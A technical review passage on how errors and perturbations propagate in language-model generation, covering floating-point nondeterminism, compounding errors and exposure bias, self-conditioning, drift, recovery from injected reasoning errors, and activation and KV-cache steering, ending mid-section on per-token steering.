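Some inference methods do not commit to a token at every step. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds the model an average of all token vectors, weighted by their next-token probabilities. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simple version of this loop, with a fixed prompt followed by a single vector $x$ that each step replaces with

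$$F(x) = \sum_v p_v(x)\,e_v, \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big).$$

Here $e_v$ is the vector of token $v$, $z(x)$ holds the logits and $T$ is the temperature. In a model that uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, the Jacobian of the loop is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network from its input vector to its final normalized state and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the next-token probabilities. The covariance is large when several different tokens compete and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

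Two competing tokens are enough to see the effect of temperature. If $p$ is the probability of the leading token, a change in the logit gap moves the fed-back vector from one token's vector toward the other's at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$:

| Temperature | Rate at a gap of 1 | Rate at an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding. The rate falls to zero where one token is the most likely and grows without limit where the top tokens tie. Choosing a token therefore removes small differences from the next input at almost every step and greatly magnifies them at a few. In ordinary generation, the KV cache still preserves the differences that the token removes. In Jones's loop, the cache holds only the fixed prompt, so those differences are lost.

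Lyapunov exponents work well for this smooth loop. Depending on the temperature and the strength of an added steering vector, the loop either settles into a repeating cycle or moves chaotically, with a positive exponent. Jones ran Qwen2.5-0.5B twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped requests into batches. In 190 of 192 chaotic settings, the resulting rounding difference grew to more than 1% of the state's size, close to the step predicted from the exponent. In 182 of 192 periodic settings, it stayed below 1% for all 1,500 steps. With BF16 numbers, this contrast between chaotic and periodic settings disappeared, and nearly all pairs of runs separated within a step or two.

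This growth can be invisible in the most probable tokens. In another test, these tokens repeated in an exact cycle for 2,000 steps in 65 of 182 chaotic settings, while the internal vector never repeated. In one case the exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small difference doubled about every eight steps while the same seven tokens kept repeating. Conversely, under ordinary greedy decoding, two texts can diverge without any prior growth in the internal difference.

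Jones also tested whether continuous feedback makes final answers less stable. Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 GSM8K problems in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8:

| What the model receives at each step | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of token vectors (Soft Thinking) | 21% |
| Vector of the most probable token only | 17.6% |
| Emitted token, in ordinary greedy decoding | 2.3% |

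The first two rates did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to attribute the changed answers to the continuous vectors. The rate for ordinary decoding was probably low because ordinary decoding solved 89% of the problems. The Soft Thinking setup solved only 22% to 30%, and a model that fails on most problems has fewer stable answers to begin with. Some kind of feedback does matter, though. When Jones gave both runs the same recorded sequence of averaged vectors, so that differences could not return through the input, only 6% of answers changed.

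### Identical requests on a busy server

Users see these effects when they send the same prompt twice at temperature zero and get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the main cause is that the number of other requests the server is handling varies. This changes the batch size, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The differences are often blamed on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time.

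The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the reply gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since only 8 replies diverged from the rest there, most of the variety came from later near-ties. After the company replaced the software's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

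Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. Runs that spanned two days therefore received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the texts diverged for that reason alone. When the researchers fixed the date, between 31% and 100% of texts still differed between GPUs in BF16, depending on the model and task, and the first difference came after an average of 65 to 208 tokens.

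### Different wording and different answers

Most of these figures count any changed token, including harmless ones. For example, both versions of the Feynman reply are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. When Cooper and colleagues made the arithmetic in the linear layers identical on all three GPUs, only one of the 381,426 tokens that Qwen3-4B wrote for GSM8K flipped. A difference of about 0.00000006 had arisen in the first layer's attention on one GPU and grown through the residual stream until it changed which of two almost exactly tied tokens the model chose. The texts then diverged, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

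Yuan and colleagues measured how much the effect changes scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, GPU counts of two and four, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across setups in BF16. The length figures are averaged over the problems in each test.

| Model | AIME'24 accuracy (points) | MATH500 accuracy (points) | AIME'24 length (tokens) | MATH500 length (tokens) |
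|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The 9.15 points come from AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. The percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although more than 90% of its texts differed between setups. Some answers may have changed without affecting the score, but most of the changed texts probably reached the same result. In FP32, only 2.2% of the texts differed.

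Output length varied far more in the reasoning models than in the other two. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, so their outputs had more chances to diverge and more room to differ afterward. A near-tie between candidate tokens early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a much longer or shorter route to the same answer.

Hardware still influences the output when tokens are drawn at random, but averaging over many runs makes that influence harder to see. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 64 times per AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results. The averages varied by 0.37 points between setups in BF16 and by 0.74 in FP32. Since they varied more in FP32, the more precise format, most of this spread probably comes from the random draws rather than rounding.

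Answers are most likely to change when the model reaches its length limit. Jones changed the batch layout for three reasoning models on GSM8K and found that 10% to 22% of answers changed with ordinary random sampling, and 14% to 29% with Soft Thinking. Nearly all of these changes were on problems where at least one run hit the limit of 1,536 thinking steps or 256 answer tokens. When both runs finished within the limits, none of the 477 answers from ordinary sampling changed, and 3 of the 480 from Soft Thinking did.

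When Jones raised the limit to 4,096 steps of thinking for one of the models, 17.2% of its sampled answers on a set of 128 problems still changed. The problems a model finishes within a short limit are also likely to be the easier ones, where several routes lead to the right answer, so the very low rates for finished problems may not hold for harder ones that need long reasoning.

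## Do mistakes in the text accumulate over long generations?

Most token flips from rounding are harmless changes of wording. But a flip can also start a real mistake, such as a wrong number in a calculation, and everything the model writes afterward then depends on text that contains the mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2023 debate that such mistakes doom models that write one token at a time.

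Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the assumptions behind this argument. Every step is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and the model never corrects an error. The chance of completing $t$ steps successfully is then $p^t$. With $p = 0.99$, it is 37% after 100 steps. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$ is

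$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

which gives even odds at 69 steps.

Sinha and colleagues emphasize that, under the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the task a model has even odds of completing ten times as long, at 693 steps. When they wrote, the research organization METR had found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, halving the error rate per step in that time is enough to produce this doubling.

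### Adding recovery

The result changes if the model can recover. Suppose that a correct run goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a run that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. The share of runs in error, $q_t$, then follows

$$q_{t+1} = (1-r)\,q_t + e\,(1-q_t),$$

and, starting from zero, it approaches $e/(e+r)$. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, the limit is 4.8%. The share is already 4.3% after 10 steps and stays below 5% however long the run. Without recovery, 63% of runs would be in error after 100 steps.

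Recovery doesn't change the chance of making no mistake in 100 steps, which is still 37%, so it helps only on tasks where a mistake can be undone. The recovery model assumes that $e$ and $r$ stay constant. If mistakes in the context make new mistakes more likely or recovery less likely, the share of runs in error will settle at a higher level or keep rising.

### Exposure bias

Mistakes might accumulate because a language model is trained on human-written text but has to continue its own text when it generates. During training, it predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it. After it makes a mistake in generation, the context is unlike those it trained on, and it may be more likely to make another. The harm caused by this mismatch is called exposure bias.

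Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on this harm using results from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when it continues human text, and let $R$ be its total error over $T$ tokens of its own text. Then

$$T\epsilon \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; T^2\epsilon.$$

At the lower limit, the model makes no extra errors from writing its own context. At the upper limit, the error per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the total error grows with the square of the length. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the limits are 1 and 100 wrong steps. The model with no recovery would average 37 wrong steps, and the one with 20% recovery would average 4.6.

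Arora and colleagues then measured the accumulation in the smallest GPT-2. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles served as the expert, and the error was the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. They found that total error grew "near-quadratically" on texts of up to 512 tokens, but their figures suggest slower growth. At 512 tokens, total error with greedy decoding was 61% above the lower limit, whereas the upper limit is 512 times the lower one. They also report that the excess percentage grew almost linearly with length, which would mean that doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens multiplied total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

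The excess depended on how the model chose its tokens. It was 39% with ordinary random sampling and 25% at a temperature of 1.2. With greedy decoding, the model often got stuck in loops, in one case repeating a single sentence. Arora and colleagues suggest that randomness keeps the model out of such contexts. Perplexity on human text does not reveal the problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the average error per token, but only weakly with the error in the model's own text (0.40).

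An earlier study had found almost no accumulation. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either human text or its own. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human text should have been clearly better, and the gap should have widened with longer passages. The difference was only about 1% to 2% and did not grow much as the passage lengthened from 20 to 100 tokens. Similarly, after 60 tokens, human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 for human text and 3.59 for the model's own.

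He and colleagues also replaced 30% of the tokens in the human text with random ones. This lowered the quality of the continuation by about 10%, and the effect faded as the model wrote more. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets exposure bias.

The two studies used different text lengths and different measures of error. If the 39% excess under random sampling had built up evenly, it would have been about 8% at 100 tokens, still more than He and colleagues found. But the error measure in the GPT-2 study has no upper limit, so a few very strange contexts can dominate the average, while the divergences that He and colleagues used are bounded. Neither study checked whether the text was correct, and a model that becomes fluent again after a false statement may still be repeating or building on it.

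### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step has one right answer. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running sum and reports the new sum. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from executing the steps.

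They measured task accuracy, the share of runs without any mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest update is correct even if the previous sum was wrong. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new errors more often.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest (4 billion parameters each) were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% to produce that drop, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs got longer, which contradicts the assumption of a constant $p$.

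The fall in accuracy could be due to the length of the context or to the errors in it. To separate these, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlling the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone does some harm. This harm shrank with model size and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

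Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same source as a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model trained to predict likely continuations will continue a history full of errors with more errors, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

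Self-conditioning does not have to grow without limit. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the error rate is $e_0 + k f$, where $f$ is the share of errors in the history so far. If $k$ is below 1, that share settles at

$$f^* = \frac{e_0}{1-k}.$$

With $e_0 = 1\%$ and $k = 0.5$, the error rate's limit is 2%. With $k = 0.9$ the limit is 10%, but the rate approaches it so slowly that errors make up only about 4% of the history after 100 steps and 6% after 10,000. In a run of any practical length, the error rate would rise steadily even though it has a limit.

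The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. These models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that thinking models may avoid it because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and because the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model reasons about each turn afresh.

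When the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, ordinary models lasted longer because they saw fewer of their own mistakes. Instructing models to check their previous answer helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context sooner, and Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

The running sum is a favorable case for thinking models because the dictionary and all the earlier words remain in the context, so a model can recompute the sum without relying on any earlier answer. Many real tasks don't allow this. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an unsuccessful search. These percentages rest on their reading of the annotations, and they did not control the agents' histories.

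### Errors that persist without growing

An error can also stay in the text at a constant size. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far. It also had to write the record's code and the sum of two numbers, or just a word marking a duplicate if it had seen the code before. In 20 runs on each of two machines, 16,000 steps in total, the model never miscounted the records.

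Serval then changed one of the model's own answers around step 100, adding 10 to the counter. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value, and 16 to 20 steps later it was still exactly 10 too high, so the error neither compounded nor washed out. Turn accuracy was perfect after the change because each step added 1 correctly, even though the run had permanently failed by the standard of task accuracy.

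When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the counter returned to the right value after one or two steps in all 20 runs. So the model could use the correct count when given it, but did not recount the records on its own. Because the reminder appeared at every step, the experiment does not show whether a single reminder would have been enough.

The counter was less robust to distraction. When a block of irrelevant text came before each message, it failed in all 20 runs on both machines, although the text had little or no effect on adding the two numbers. A zero error rate without irrelevant text is therefore a poor guide to the error rate with it.

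The ledger also shows how an error rate can rise because later steps are harder, without any feedback from earlier errors. Mistakes in recognizing duplicates became about six times as frequent after step 200. But when a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The increase came from duplicates of codes that had last appeared further back, which can occur only late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates.

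*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests the $p^t$ argument on a task where a single error makes the result wrong. A model computes MD5, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier results. To have a 50% chance of getting them all right, the model would need to be 99.65% accurate on each call. The study makes the basic operations more reliable by sampling each one several times and comparing the answers. If single attempts fail 1% of the time, the chance of 196 correct steps is 14%. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts at each step raises that chance to 94%.

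Voting works this well only when the attempts fail independently. Sinha and colleagues found that it barely helped on the running sum, where all attempts share the same context, including any errors in it. Voting also doesn't protect information that the model never writes down. Serval notes that in the MD5 task the model lost track of the round number, which it had to keep implicitly, whereas the ledger's written counter stayed correct.

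### Failed attempts in the context

Thinking does not protect models from every kind of error in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions to it, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on ten problems from AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

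| Model | No failed solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

The proprietary models, all from 2025, lost little accuracy, though some scored so close to 100% that these problems were too easy to test them well. On a similar set from the following year, one failed solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%.

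The two studies got opposite results with Qwen3 thinking models. A likely reason is that the errors differ in content. The model can ignore a wrong running sum, which is only a number, but a failed solution contains reasoning about the problem the model has to solve and is usually partly right. Cheng and colleagues tested how failed solutions influence models in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and found that solutions the models wrote after seeing a failed one resembled it more than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

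Telling the model that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly concluded that the solution was wrong, its accuracy remained far below its unaided level, whereas the Nemotron models mostly recovered. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answer repeatedly, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts improved.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) extends the finding to long factual answers. It edits the text a model has already written and checks the statements that follow. More errors in the earlier text led to more errors later, and greater length also increased errors on its own. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten statements, so a recent stretch of correct statements doesn't cancel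 the influence of older mistakes.

If errors spread through the context, limiting the context available to each step should contain them. *LEAD* (2026) compares two ways to do this on long puzzles and algorithms. Splitting the task into separate steps made execution more reliable than cutting off the older part of the context. But isolating the steps also keeps out information, so it suits tasks in which each step needs only a small, known part of what came before.

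### Drift that levels off

In a conversation, the question is often whether a model still follows its original instructions, which is harder to score than a sum. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that departures from the instructions settle at a stable level. They measured drift at turn $t$ as the KL divergence $D_t$ between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference, and described it by

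$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ is negative when drift is high and positive when drift is low, it acts as a restoring force, and drift fluctuates around an equilibrium.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models rewrote a passage under fixed rules over eight turns while the user increasingly asked for changes that broke the rules. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a set goal and manner. Drift did not grow steadily in either experiment. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal lowered average drift by 6% to 12%.

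To test for a restoring force, the researchers fitted the change in drift from one turn to the next as a linear function of the current drift, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. The equilibrium is $-a/b$, and $1+b$ is the share of a deviation from equilibrium that carries over to the next turn.

| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Share carried over | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
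| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The negative slopes that Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force could also arise without one. Unrelated random values around a fixed average give a slope of −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Most of the slopes are close to −1, which is consistent with the measured drift on each turn being independent of the drift on the turn before. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and in such a short series even a random walk, in which deviations never fade, tends to produce a negative slope.

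The fitted values also conflict with the theory. Its bound on drift requires the share of each deviation that carries over to be between 0 and 1, but only one of the six rows meets this condition. In the last row, each deviation would be followed by one 44% larger in the opposite direction, so the estimated equilibrium would be unstable. Reminders slightly raised the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the paper reports a consistent fall.

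The measure may hide some accumulation. GPT-4.1 is given the original goal, but also the same conversation as the model under test, including every earlier departure from the instructions. If those departures influence GPT-4.1 as well, the two models can stay equally far apart while the conversation moves away from its goal. The data therefore support only the conclusion that drift did not visibly grow over a few turns.

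The customer experiment is also relevant to persona drift, the tendency of a model to fall out of an assigned character. A second model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for its fit with the customer's profile, the goal and the conversation so far. Without reminders, average scores were only 2.7 to 2.9, but they held steady or rose slightly over the turns. Because the score combines three criteria, a decline in one could go unnoticed. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues in which larger models shifted more in personality over a conversation, and they think self-conditioning has the same cause, with the model drifting toward a character that makes errors.

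### Recovery from errors inserted into reasoning

The recovery rate $r$ should be highest in models trained to check their own work. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested this in nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026). They interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points, changed the text and let the model continue from there eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

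On 600 competition problems, all but the smallest model usually still reached the right answer after an interruption. Earlier interruptions did more harm than later ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in one solution, with room to reason after each. This is far from the $p^t$ argument's assumption that a single error is fatal.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the text. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ continued the smallest model's disturbed reasoning, it succeeded on 97% of problems. The smallest model succeeded on 67% when it continued QwQ's reasoning and 65% when it continued its own.

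Models also wrote more text when they recovered. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and about five times as long in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The Wikipedia paragraph made it 53% to 665% longer. A model with a fixed token budget could therefore run out of tokens before correcting an error.

After a disturbance, the models often expressed doubt with words such as "Wait", and did so more than usual for about five sentences. On logic problems, when the disturbance was the start of unrelated reasoning inserted early in the solution, adding "Wait" after it raised the success rate by 20.5 percentage points. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised it by less than one point, perhaps because the models already doubted such steps. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far halved how often the models expressed doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change.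 This fits the idea that doubt helps, but the paraphrase also changed the style of the whole text, so the reduced doubt may not be what lowered accuracy.

These success rates come from tests that favored recovery. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and the correct steps before the disturbance remained in the text, so the model could compare them with the error. Some failures may have nothing to do with the disturbance, since a model that solved a problem once may fail on another attempt. To account for this, the paper reports recovery as a percentage of the success rate without any disturbance.

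A right answer also doesn't prove that the model corrected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates cases where the model fixes an inserted error from cases where it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. The latter suggest that the model never relied on the altered step. Models fixed the error in only 27% of the disturbed continuations. This figure can't be compared with the success rates above because it excludes right answers that don't mention the error.

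Inserted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognize and fix artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning. This hardly improved performance even on simple tasks, because the skill carried over poorly to the models' own mistakes. Even after identifying their own mistakes, the models often repeated them. A wrong step that another model wrote may be an unlikely continuation for the model that has to continue from it, whereas a model's own mistakes are continuations it was likely to produce. Success rates after inserted errors therefore probably overestimate $r$ for the errors that arise in ordinary use.

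## Activation steering: what persists and what the model undoes

Unlike a wrong token, which enters at the input, a steering vector enters partway through the network. It can affect later text through the remaining layers at the same token, the altered keys and values that those layers write into the KV cache, and the tokens that the model then emits. Only the emitted tokens can carry its effect to the layers before the injection.

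### Separating the cache from the text

Vitenko (2026) measured the cache route on its own. The paper's method, VERS, shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a fixed vector after layer 20 at paragraph breaks, where the model might otherwise start checking its work with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko ran 789 answers written under steering (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector at the same places as before and once without it. Both runs processed the same tokens, so any difference between them had to come from the vector's immediate effect or from the cache.

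Right after a steered break, the vector multiplied the probability of the emitted token by a median of 793, enough to raise it from 0.1% to 79%. At all other tokens, where the vector could act only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. In this setup, steering directly changes the token right after the break and affects later tokens almost entirely through the changed text.

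The setup also makes a weak effect through the cache more likely. An injection after layer 20 changes the keys and values in only the last eight of the model's 28 layers, and only about 1% of the tokens in these answers followed a steered break. Adding a vector early in the network at every token could change far more of the cache.

In an earlier test with a similar vector, the effect did not fade over long answers. Between the 31st and 50th paragraphs, none of the steered paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt, compared with 46.8% of unsteered paragraphs and 43.1% when Vitenko added a random vector of the same length. The method adds the vector again at every break, so this result shows that repeated injections keep working but doesn't show whether a single injection would last.

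### Steering only the start

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested their method, Prefix Steering, which adds a vector only at the last token of the prompt or, in a longer version, at that token and the first four generated tokens. They compared both versions with steering at every token, an instruction in the prompt, and no steering, using Qwen3 models (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion).

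Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. The other two asked the model to end its solution to a math problem with the answer in a box or in plain text. Strong steering can damage a model's general abilities, so the researchers also measured accuracy on exam questions or on the math problems.

Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but reduced accuracy more. On the task of refusing harmful requests, steering OLMo 3 7B beyond a short prefix added only modest control. But full steering was stronger in some settings, and prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, so steering one token is enough only for some models and tasks.

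The choice of strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. Zhu and Zhu tried vectors 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times as long as a typical state, and chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. If full steering works best at a strength of 0.3, the nearest strengths they tried were 0.1, which is too weak, and 1, which may be too damaging.

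Refusals are the clearest example of how one steered token can influence a whole reply. In one case, the model's first word after steering was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. A reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whether or not the cache contributes. The answer format is harder to explain this way, because it appears only at the end of a solution that can run to thousands of tokens. Either attention still reads the steered token's altered keys and values, or something in the text leads the model to use the format. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Vitenko's replay could do so by processing the same solution without the vector. If the model still used the requested format, the text would be enough to explain it.

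Their mathematical analysis shows how the cache route could work. An instruction adds tokens for attention to read, and changing an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head. Suppose the head gives the last prompt token a weight $a_t$ and an added instruction token a weight $a_p$, before dividing by the total of all weights. If the tokens' values are $v_t$ and $v_p$, the steered token can replace both when its new weight and value are

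$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

The weighted sum of values and the total weight are then the same as with the instruction, so the head's output is too. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a single vector can achieve this if some direction changes the dot product of the token's key with the query without changing the token's value.

The proof covers one head in one layer, with the rest of the context fixed. The vector also depends on the query, which changes at every later token, so the match becomes less exact as the query moves away from the one used to build the vector. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with this distance and with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

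The same analysis gives a rate of exchange between strength and duration. If attention weights stay fixed, adding a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$ has the same effect on a later token as adding it only at position $j$ with strength

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j}.$$

If a later token attends equally to 128 steered positions, steering only one of them requires 128 times the strength to match the attention output of steering them all. Double the strength is enough if that one position receives half of the attention. Of the strengths tested, the predicted one came closest to reproducing the attention output of steering every position, but Zhu and Zhu caution that it may not be the best for controlling behavior.

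### Editing the cache directly

A researcher can also leave the residual stream alone and change what attention reads from the past. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt and then edited the keys and values of one prompt token in every layer:

$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v.$$

The vectors $S^k$ and $S^v$ are average differences between prompts whose examples show their reasoning and prompts whose examples give only the answers. The coefficients $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength. After this one edit, generation runs as usual.

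The edit changed the text far beyond the next token. Llama-3.1-8B's average reply grew from 156 tokens to 297. Across six small models and four reasoning tests, greedy decoding was more accurate with the edit than without it in 20 of 24 comparisons, and more accurate than with conventional activation steering in 19. Many differences were about a point or less, and no model gained a full point on GSM8K. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, improved from 66.2% to 73.6% accuracy on a set of harder math problems.

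Belitsky and colleagues argue that steering at every step compounds through later layers and later tokens, while an edit to a cached entry cannot compound because the entry no longer changes. The edited entry does stay fixed, and editing it avoids repeated injections. But each new token reads edited entries in every layer, so changes can build up in its residual stream, and its own altered keys and values then enter the cache.

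The effect of steering depends on which layers it edits. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers cached values without changing the keys, and finds that editing only the layers between 33% and 66% of the network's depth has as much effect as editing every layer.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, when they tried to turn one character into another. Llama-3.1-8B played a terse nurse, and at every step they replaced part of its K/V cache with entries from a run in which it played an anxious programmer. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the programmer's typical phrases per 100 words, in reasonably varied text. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced almost none, and layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, but in very repetitive text.

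The replacement entries also contained information about the words the programmer had already written. When Sun and colleagues made both runs process the same tokens, the middle layers still produced 10.7 phrases per 100 words, so that information was not the whole cause. The evidence comes from one pair of characters, one question and ten replies of 50 tokens per condition.

### Steering every token

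When every token receives the vector, new injections add to whatever earlier ones have left in the cache and the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe this with a simple recurrence. Let $s_t$ be how far the state at token $t$ lies along the desired direction, and $\bar s$ its usual level without steering. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\,s_t + (1-\phi)\,\bar s + g\,m_t + \eta_t,$$

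where $m_t$ is 1 if the method steers token $t$ and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the shift from one injection, $\phi$ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token and $\eta_t$ is noise.

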